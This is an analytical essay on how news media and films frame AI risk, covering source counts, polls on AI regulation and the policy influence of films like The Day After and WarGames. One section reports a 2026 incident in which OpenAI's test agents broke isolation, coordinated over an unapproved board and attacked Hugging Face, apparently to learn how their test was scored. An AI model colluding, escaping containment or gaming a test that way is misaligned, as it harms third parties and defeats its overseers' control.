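Even if every article were labeled correctly, the results would depend on how the researchers defined their categories. North American right-wing outlets ranked highest on societal risks in the 27-country study, at 58.8%, while American right-wing outlets ranked lowest on socioeconomic and environmental risks in the six-country study, at 25.7%. Both results can be true because the 27-country study's societal category includes political deception and manipulation, which fall under malicious use or misinformation in the six-country study. Right-wing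 outlets wrote a lot about AI being used to manipulate politics and less about AI taking jobs.

Neither study measures how prominent a risk is within an article, a weakness Entman criticized in older content analyses. An article that describes the fear of extinction to mock it may also count as covering the risk.

Both samples also leave out most articles behind paywalls. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 26% of the articles they wanted for the larger study and 17.5% for the smaller one. Newspapers that charge readers may employ more specialist reporters, and the results provide little evidence about what those reporters write.

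### Who gets quoted?

Journalists with little technical training depend on other people to tell them what AI can do. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage by six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as governments. The industry sources were mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles.

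The Reuters Institute has described the 33% in two ways. Its press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, calls it a share of news articles, while its *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* calls it a share of individual sources. The second reading fits better with another of the institute's articles, which reports that academics made up about 17% of sources. Only 4% of the news articles cited anyone from civil society, such as campaigners or charities, according to *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), which gives the same figure for a study of German media.

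Those numbers are out of date, since they come from four years before ChatGPT. Newer studies still find companies ahead, but the size of their lead depends on what the researchers count.

The highest figures come from García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*. They used a language model to list the organisations named in 37,954 articles about AI, published between 2018 and 2024 in two leading newspapers from each of Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. Companies appeared in 88.3% of the articles, universities and research institutes in 50.2%, nongovernmental organisations in 31.5% and trade unions in 3.8%. The newspapers named companies about 89 times for each time they named a union.

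But an article can name a company without giving it a say, for example by accusing Google of stealing writers' work or merely mentioning Google Maps. The study also measured tone. The average mention of a business was very slightly negative in *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and slightly positive in the other five papers. Although companies got the most attention, their coverage was not the most favourable, as academic institutions and nongovernmental organisations came out positive in all eight papers.

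Newspapers in the same country could differ in how often they named campaigners and unions. *The Guardian* named a nongovernmental organisation in 43.9% of its articles and a union in 9.7%, compared with 32.2% and 2.7% for *The Times*. This matters for coverage of regulation because campaigners and unions are among those most likely to call for it.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) counted the people quoted or mentioned in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of those quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies, and the rest came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations.

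Barakat also noticed how the newspaper introduced the people it quoted. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but described people from technology companies simply as AI experts. Another named its industry experts but reported the warnings of "civil society groups and academics" without saying who they were. Readers could easily conclude that people in the industry have knowledge about AI while everyone else only has concerns.

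The conclusion is broader than the evidence, which covers three months of one newspaper. Barakat also works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology. Some of the imbalance is hard to object to, since a reporter covering a product launch has to talk to the company launching it. The imbalance is a bigger problem when the reporter also quotes a company executive on whether the product is dangerous.

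German newspapers were more balanced. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, studied the people quoted in ten publications between November 2022 and April 2024, and found scientists and businesspeople in nearly equal numbers. Among the people quoted, knowing how to build an AI product was much more common than being able to explain how the technology works and where it fails, which left readers with too few independent assessments.

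The studies use different measures, so the rows below show who ranks highest in each sample but cannot show a trend across samples.

| News studied | What the figures count | Companies | Academics | Government | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, 2018 study | Sources, except civil society | 33% | About 17% | About 5 to 6% | Cited in 4% of articles |
| Ten German publications, 2022 to 2024 | People quoted | About equal with scientists | About equal with businesspeople | Not compared here | Not compared here |
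| *The New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% | Part of the other 33% | Part of the other 33% |
| Eight newspapers in four countries, 2018 to 2024 | Articles naming an organisation | 88.3% | 50.2% | Not reported | 31.5% (unions 3.8%) |

The table's figures for civil society, 4% and 31.5%, don't show a rise because the studies counted different things. The British study counted articles that cited civil society as a source, while the four-country study counted any mention of an organisation's name.

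### What about remedies?

These studies mostly measure how articles define the problem, which is the first of the four things Entman thought a frame could do. None of them counts how often articles recommend a law, a pause or an international agreement. The 27-country study had a category for risks related to governing AI, but the researchers left it out of their main results because GPT-4o could not identify it reliably enough.

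Two other studies come closer to the subject. Lemke, Trein and Varone compiled 6,421 statements from German newspapers, parliamentary debates and government consultations to see how politicians, interest groups, experts and officials define AI as a policy problem. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) examines how Spanish online newspapers present the European Union's main law on AI. Both studies are about politics within Europe, where a law already exists. A count of how often American and Chinese newspapers mention a treaty between the two countries would be more useful for judging whether the public hears about one.

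The figures on speakers give some reason to expect that remedies get less space than risks. A chief executive can describe a danger and then explain what his company is doing about it, which gives the reporter a complete story. Inspectors come up only if somebody mentions them, and the people most likely to do so are seldom quoted. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it with the same newspapers.

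### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real event in 2026 closely resembled the invented one about a freight company. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

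METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published reports on the same day.

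The headlines in the table illustrate how differently news organisations could present the same events. They were chosen because they differ, so they cannot show which frame was most common.

| Outlet and month | Headline | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, August | "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report" | The machines | None |
| Fortune, August | "OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face" | A rogue machine | Investigation, at most |
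| Axios, August | "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" | The company's rules | Better company rules |
| Axios, September | "OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach" | The company | Political scrutiny |

AFP wrote that the agents "coordinated" an attack, which makes them sound like a gang. The September headline from Axios doesn't mention agents, and a reader who saw only that headline might think OpenAI's staff had caused an ordinary data breach. METR's findings partly support both versions. Hundreds of agents worked together without permission, but they could do so only because OpenAI had failed to keep them apart.

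Timing explains some of the difference. AFP and Fortune were covering the publication of technical reports about what the agents did, while Axios was covering a company announcement and then a senator's inquiry. An outlet can switch frames within weeks because the news has changed, without its editors changing their minds about AI.

The sources in these stories only partly fit the pattern the studies found. OpenAI was a main source on its own failure, as companies often are. But much of the detail came from METR and Redwood, outside groups of a kind that rarely appeared in British coverage in 2018. The stories also had a government source in Senator Josh Hawley, who opened the inquiry.

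A September Reuters headline, "OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules", addressed weak regulation more directly, but even there the company proposed the remedy. None of the five headlines mentions an agreement between countries, although the United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

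## Do these portrayals change what the public thinks about governing AI?

Nobody seems to have shown that a film, book or video about AI changed what the public wants governments to do about it. In experiments, reading a few frightening headlines or articles makes people think worse of AI, at least for the rest of the session. But researchers seldom report whether those people want a different law or treaty. Campaigners may overestimate how much films need to change public opinion, because most Americans already say AI is developing too fast. Their views on an agreement with China are much less clear.

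### What people already want

The newest polls include two American ones from the autumn of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute in Chicago. El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report, gives the results of the other, which Quinnipiac University released after the White House accord of 29 September.

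Two academic surveys give more detail on public and expert opinion about who should make the rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers. In the table, only the words in quotation marks are the original wording.

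| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026, American adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right speed? | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026, Americans | What should happen to the development of powerful AI? | 47% slow it down and 30% pause it, in both cases to assess its safety; 14% keep the present pace; 5% speed it up |
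| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025, seven countries | "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" | The average answer was on the "agree" side in every country |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, American voters | "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" | Over 50% international bodies, about 26% technology companies |

The two American polls agree fairly well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted to slow or pause development, while 64% in the AP-NORC poll said it was going too fast. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since Quinnipiac's options included a good reason for slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports similar results from another poll from September, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

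About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives protecting workers the same prominence. The parties differ more on how fast AI is developing, which worries about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans.

Support for international rules is much weaker than support for rules in general. In a conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

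Respondents preferred proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. International proposals beat national ones by only about 3 points. They did better for AI in war than for AI at work or in policing. But they had no advantage in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

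That seems to conflict with the finding that a majority of American voters wanted international bodies to manage the risks. The list of answers probably explains the difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' international option covered treaties, intergovernmental organisations and nongovernmental organisations, so someone who trusts charities but dislikes treaties could have picked it. The alternatives included technology companies and national governments, which many voters distrust. Lundgren and Tallberg's design is the better guide because it varied the level of the rules separately from who enforces them.

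### What happens when a question mentions China

Support for AI rules remained surprisingly high when Quinnipiac's pollsters mentioned possible drawbacks. Of their respondents, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race. But 69% also said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China. The last two figures add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers.

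Those answers conflict only if people have to choose between them. A pause by the United States alone would force that choice, but a treaty might not, because China would have to stop too. None of the questions above included such a treaty as an option.

AP-NORC's figure for competing with China is lower, at slightly under half, but it counts only those who called it "extremely" or "very" important, so its respondents didn't necessarily care less. Republicans considered it more important than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part, was fed up with the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

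An experiment can show how many minds a mention of China changes. Comparing polls can't, because their questions differ in other ways too. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe an experiment from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article that urged the United States to stay ahead, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or gave the same warning with an appeal to common humanity.

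Zhang and Dafoe then asked people whether they supported investing more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether they supported cooperating with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people mildly supported both policies, and those who supported one were barely less likely to support the other.

The articles did little to change this. The exception was the plain warning about war, which reduced support for military investment. None of the articles, including the one about common humanity, clearly increased support for cooperation. That is discouraging for a film like *The AI Doc*, whose ending relies on viewers moving from fear of the race to support for talks. But the result predates ChatGPT and concerns weapons rather than superintelligence.

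### Supporting a rule without knowing what it involves

People in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also rated each proposal separately. Even the less popular features, such as letting companies regulate themselves, received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many people approve of almost anything called regulation. The researchers limited each proposal to three features so that people could compare them easily, but a real treaty has far more.

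Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, Chinese inspectors would be allowed into American data centres, and governments would forbid research into more efficient AI. A voter who wants international bodies to manage AI may never have considered either measure. Learning about them might lower support, but it might also raise it among people who had assumed that nobody could catch a country that cheated.

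Some of the support may come from distrust of AI executives, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a national American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government or saw AI as risky were more inclined to support slowing AI down or banning advanced systems.

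Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between general support for regulation and trust in either governments or technology companies. Perhaps nearly everyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", so trust matters only once someone proposes a ban. If that is right, a film could win support for a ban just by making executives look untrustworthy, without teaching its audience anything about the ban.

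### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Several of the scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought that narratives about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, and critics who focus on present harms often say the same. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British).

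Each person saw five news headlines with their opening lines, or none. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present dangers such as bias, and a third about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in subject but not in writing quality. People in the first experiment then rated what AI could do. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years and how much each would matter, and those in the third answered all of these questions.

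The table gives the difference between people who saw the catastrophic headlines and people who saw none.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
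| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

You would get a rise of 0.28 if 28 out of every 100 people moved up one step on the five-point scale and the rest stayed put. That is a modest effect, but it came from only five headlines, which take a minute or two to read.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms. People also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even right after reading the catastrophic headlines.

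Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence for the distraction claim. A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, overstates this result when it takes the study to show that the claim "simply is not true". The study measured what people worry about, which has no fixed limit. Legislators' time is limited, so an hour of hearings on superintelligence could replace an hour on facial recognition even if every voter cared about both.

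In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. In the second, they asked about AI policies. Their article focuses on the ratings of risk and does not report whether the catastrophic headlines made anyone more likely to want a law.

### What one talk or one reading can do

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closer to testing one of the popular works directly. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

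Soares is not an independent judge of his own talk, but the paper describes its weaknesses openly. People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies carried on "largely unimpeded". The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A minority of the audience accounted for the increase. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

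| How much people already knew about the topic | Number | Went up | Same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, probably because people who have already heard an argument learn less from hearing it again. The row for experts is based on only two people who changed their minds. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a similar pattern in a 2021 American experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, where negative stories had more influence on people who understood less about AI. A film that persuades newcomers may therefore have very little effect when the same people watch it again.

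Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Of the published results from these exposure studies, this is the closest to a measure of policy views, but it doesn't show which policies people support. Someone who wants a worldwide halt and someone who wants more money for laboratory research could both agree with the statement.

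Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a written warning on less committed readers. Between January and May 2026, they paid 100 Americans to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, a set they called "Doomsday". One excerpt compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. They analysed answers from the 97 who passed a reading test.

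After reading the articles, these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for the first change is overwhelming. The readers' answers were about 147,000 times more likely if their average view had changed than if it had not. For testing, the ratio was 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The results were inconclusive on whether readers' views changed about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which was roughly the subject of the articles.

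The result on testing is less certain than it looks. To avoid repeating themselves, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If the later questions tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if the reading had no effect. The question about society was the same each time, so that result is more reliable. The researchers also analysed the Doomsday readers without comparing them to a group who had read something else.

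In the main part of their study, another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some of the articles described the software as though it were a person that thinks and decides. This wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. So AFP's statement that AI agents "coordinated" an attack may have mattered less for its wording than for the facts AFP chose to report, though people read the study's articles in one sitting, so it can't show the effect of years of such headlines.

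### What happened after *The Day After*

*The Day After*, which Daniel Kwan mentioned when comparing AI with nuclear weapons, is the best-studied frightening film about a technology. ABC broadcast the drama, which depicts a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983, and about 100 million Americans watched. The network had advertised the date for weeks, so researchers could question people before and after the broadcast.

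Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985) that the television film *The Day After* had more effect on how much people thought about nuclear war than on what they wanted the government to do about it. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak reported somewhat larger effects in *Fallout from The Day After* (1989). Viewers became gloomier about surviving a nuclear war and said they were more willing to take part in efforts to prevent one.

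The two findings fit together fairly well. Viewers changed their minds about what a nuclear war might be like because the film had shown them one. But it never made clear who had started the war and didn't promote a particular policy, so viewers who already wanted to freeze the number of weapons and those who wanted a stronger deterrent could both take it as support. ABC followed the film with a live discussion in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's policy and the astronomer Carl Sagan attacked the arms race, which makes it harder to isolate the film's own effect.

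Like the 1983 film about nuclear weapons, *The AI Doc* leaves the terms of any agreement open. If it affects viewers in a similar way, it should be better at making them think about AI than at making them want a treaty. But most viewers in 1983 already had an opinion about nuclear weapons, which had been in the news for almost forty years. Opinions about superintelligence may be easier to change.

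These studies provide little evidence about how long an effect lasts, but research on a British climate film provides more. *The Age of Stupid* (2009) is about a man living alone in the ruined world of 2055 who looks through old footage and wonders why people did not save themselves. In *Lights, Camera… Action?* (2011), Rachel Howell surveyed viewers before the film, straight after it and again 10 to 14 weeks later.

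Right after the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change, more eager to act and more convinced they could make a difference. These changes had faded by the third survey. But some people had changed their habits, so a film may have a lasting effect if it gets viewers to act before their concern fades. Howell's audience was far from typical, since many were already very worried about the climate and in touch with campaign groups.

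### Why nobody knows what *The AI Doc* did

No published study seems to have measured how watching *The AI Doc* affects people's opinions. In September 2026 the Center for Humane Technology, whose founders appear in the film, asked supporters to share it with five people and spoke of creating "massive public pressure", but this was a hope. The film's critics have no measurements either. The academics at Dartmouth who said that it amplifies hype were giving their own judgement and did not survey the students in the room.

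The film's cinema release can't have had much direct effect on the autumn polls. It sold perhaps 130,000 tickets at most, in a country with more than 260 million adults. Even if every one of those viewers had changed their mind, the national figure would have moved by only about 0.05 percentage points. Streaming may have reached many more people, but Netflix didn't add the film until mid-September, either shortly before AP-NORC began its poll or after it had started.

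Those people had many other reasons to worry. In the months between the premiere and the polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace. The Los Angeles Times mentions that even the leaders of AI companies were asking for time, and that there were rows over data centres in that autumn's elections. Any of these could explain a rise in concern during 2026.

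Concern was also high long before the film. In July 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Among people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard two years later, 93% agreed before the talk. Some of the difference may be due to the passage of time, but it mostly reflects the kind of people who choose to attend a talk on extinction.

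Self-selection affects every comparison between people who have seen a film and people who haven't. Viewers of *The AI Doc* were probably already more interested in AI, and some bought tickets because MIRI or the Center for Humane Technology had asked them to. Surveying viewers before and after the film partly solves this. But the answers of people who already agree can't change much, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel they should rate the risk higher.

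Even if films were proven to make people more worried about AI, we still wouldn't know what they want done about it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred putting safety first. Preference for international rules was associated instead with a general belief that countries should solve problems together, even if they lose some independence. So a film that frightened an American nationalist might lead him to support strict American rules but still reject a treaty.

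Now that *The AI Doc* is on Netflix, a useful study of it would not be hard to run and would cost far less than the film did. Researchers could recruit a few thousand Americans and pay a random half to watch the film and the other half to watch something else of the same length. A month later, they would ask both groups about a specific agreement with China that includes inspections.

### Does fear make people give up?

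Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* when he explained how people feel about AI. His own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he said. Jennifer Yung Coak described a similar feeling in *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist*, her review of *The AI Doc*. She learned a great deal from the film but left just as anxious as before, and she took off a star because it lacked an overall solution.

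Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this is what to expect from stories about extinction. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine growth that keeps speeding up, and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives, so they respond better to warnings about work, relationships and mental health. The paper supports this with its own message tests. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public involved in AI policy, and a third works for a campaign agency, so they know campaigning well but are not neutral about how to do it.

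Trippenbach and colleagues' argument fits the finding that people rate immediate harms as more likely. It fits less well with Quinnipiac's poll, in which 73% of respondents said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But the researchers doubt that such worries lead to anything, and the poll doesn't show whether they do.

The Doomsday readers in Hou and colleagues' study lost confidence in safety testing, which is the sort of evidence people sometimes have in mind when they say that fear breeds despair. But people can lose faith in a weak remedy without giving up. MIRI also distrusts testing, and it responds by demanding a ban. Hou and colleagues did not ask their readers about a ban.

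The usual reply to the charge that these portrayals make people feel helpless comes from research on health campaigns. In the communication researcher Kim Witte's account, frightened people tend to act if they believe that something would work against the danger and that they could do it themselves. Otherwise they manage their fear instead, for instance by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. A warning should therefore come with a remedy that people can believe in.

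The evidence for this is good, at least for health. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 248 samples, about 27,000 people. It found that frightening messages generally made people more likely to do what the message recommended, and worked better when they also told people that the recommended step was effective and within their power. It found no conditions under which fear backfired. Similarly, Howell's cinema audience felt more capable of doing something, for a while, after watching a bleak film about the climate.

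It is less obvious how to apply this to AI. Smokers who are frightened of cancer can reduce their risk by quitting, but viewers who are frightened of superintelligence can't inspect a data centre in China. Most can only press someone else to act, and they have to believe that person will listen. ControlAI's online tool makes it easy to write to lawmakers, and thousands of people have used it. Some frightened people clearly do act when given something to do, though nobody knows how many others saw the same videos and did nothing.

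*The AI Doc* also offers a remedy, but only in the last few minutes, and reviewers disagreed about what it was. If Witte is right, that is the easiest part of the film to improve. The Center for Humane Technology's discussion guide may help viewers who download it. For AI, though, there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers give two groups the same warning, give only one of them a concrete proposal, such as a treaty with inspectors, and check weeks later which group has taken any action.

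## Have films changed what governments do?

Films have sometimes caught a leader's attention, but there is little evidence that any of them changed the course of a policy. The strongest case is *WarGames*, which prompted Ronald Reagan to ask his top general a question that led to a directive on computer security. The most famous case is *The Day After*, but the evidence linking it to the 1987 arms treaty is weaker than campaigners suggest.

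| Film | Who saw it | What they said | What followed | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* (1983) | Reagan, six weeks before the broadcast | It left him "greatly depressed" | A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles | Reagan had offered to eliminate such missiles in 1981 |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Reagan, on its opening weekend | He asked whether it could really happen | A 1984 directive on computer security | Experts had warned the Pentagon since the 1960s |
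| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) | Joe Biden, at Camp David | An aide said it gave him more to worry about | An order on AI in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | The White House was working on the order by July |
| *Slaughterbots* (2017) | Diplomats at United Nations weapons talks | The chair warned against dramatising the issue | No treaty by the end of 2025 | The talks began in 2014 |

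### Reagan, *The Day After* and the 1987 treaty

In the usual story, as told by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Reagan saw *The Day After*, gave a speech about banishing nuclear weapons from the Earth, and a few years later signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. David Craig, who has written a book about the film, goes further in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), crediting it with "a whole reversal in [Reagan's] rhetoric, his tone, his policy".

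Reagan's own notes from the time are less dramatic. After watching a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, he wrote in his diary that it was powerful and had left him greatly depressed (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). He added that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

Retellings of Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* often leave out his mention of a deterrent. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Aza Raskin quoted him as wanting to do "all we can to see that we never have nuclear war", but Reagan's diary entry also said the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent. The omission matters because deterrence was already Reagan's policy, and he took the film as a reason to continue it.

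Reagan's staff saw the film as a problem to manage. Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022), a digitised White House file, contains a memo of 3 November by Kevin Hopkins, an official who had watched the film the day before. Hopkins wanted the White House to limit the damage or turn the film to its advantage, and he drafted a television address for Reagan to give just before the broadcast. He also advised supporters of a strong defence not to attack the acting or the network, because people who had just watched Kansas burn would not care about those complaints.

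Reagan had reached a similar view by 18 November, two days before the broadcast. He wrote that *The Day After* was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that his side would "take it over" and say it showed why they must keep doing what they were doing. George Shultz made that argument in ABC's discussion after the film. On the day of the broadcast, Reagan wrote that he watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood*, but he didn't mention *The Day After*.

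US-Soviet relations worsened before they improved. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe in protest at new American missiles about to arrive there, according to the notes published with Reagan's entry for 23 November. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of how Americans received the film, reports that the two countries took more than a year to resume talks on limiting nuclear arms, and finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

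The treaty's main idea was also older than the film. Hopkins's draft address said that the United States had already proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles in Europe and that the Soviet Union had refused. The Soviet position changed after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In February 1987 he stopped demanding limits on Reagan's planned missile defences as a condition for a deal on these missiles, and the two leaders signed the treaty that December.

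A better argument for the film is that it changed Reagan's mood and made him more willing to deal with Gorbachev later. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that his approach to the Soviet Union softened between October 1983 and January 1984, before Gorbachev took over, and she counted *The Day After* among the causes. The timing fits, but other frightening events that autumn could also explain the change. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September. In early November, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. Reagan also had a briefing on America's plans for nuclear war, which he described as most sobering, on the same day that he called the film propaganda.

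Reagan already knew some of what people say the film taught him. History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* dates his first full briefing on the war plans to 26 February 1982. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* adds that the briefing outline estimated up to 80 million American deaths. Seven weeks after the briefing, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which is the very point on which Raskin says the film changed Reagan's mind.

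Intelligence reports on the war scare gave Reagan a more direct reason to talk to the Soviets. The National Security Archive (2013) quotes him concluding from the reports that perhaps the Soviets were "scared of us & think we are a threat", and adding that he would like to discuss this with them face to face. This remark would support the claim about the film if he had made it in response to the film instead of the reports.

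In his memoirs, Reagan gives *The Day After* some weight. But in Overpeck's summary, when Reagan realised that some officers thought a nuclear war winnable, he sped up research on missile defence. His refusal to limit that research at the 1986 Reykjavik summit stopped a much larger disarmament deal. If the film contributed to this, it helped create an obstacle to disarmament as well as a willingness to talk.

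The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has called it a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting him with a part in the agreement.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. Four days after the screening, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, Reagan put down his notes and told advisers and members of Congress about a film in which a teenager breaks into a defence computer. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

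Officials then spent more than a year on the problem. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, which put the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying service, in charge of protecting federal computers that held sensitive information. Many in Congress disliked giving the NSA so much control over civilian systems, and a 1987 law took some of that control away.

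Other people had been pushing for better computer security for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned in 1967 that anyone who could connect to a shared computer from outside might gain access to its secrets. The Pentagon opened a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. In the summer of 1983, news outlets reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Ware had also advised the writers of *WarGames*, which brought to the president's attention a warning that the government had largely ignored for sixteen years.

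A House subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* at a hearing on hacking in September 1983. A House report on the computer crime law of 1984 called the film's depiction of a home computer dialling into other machines realistic.

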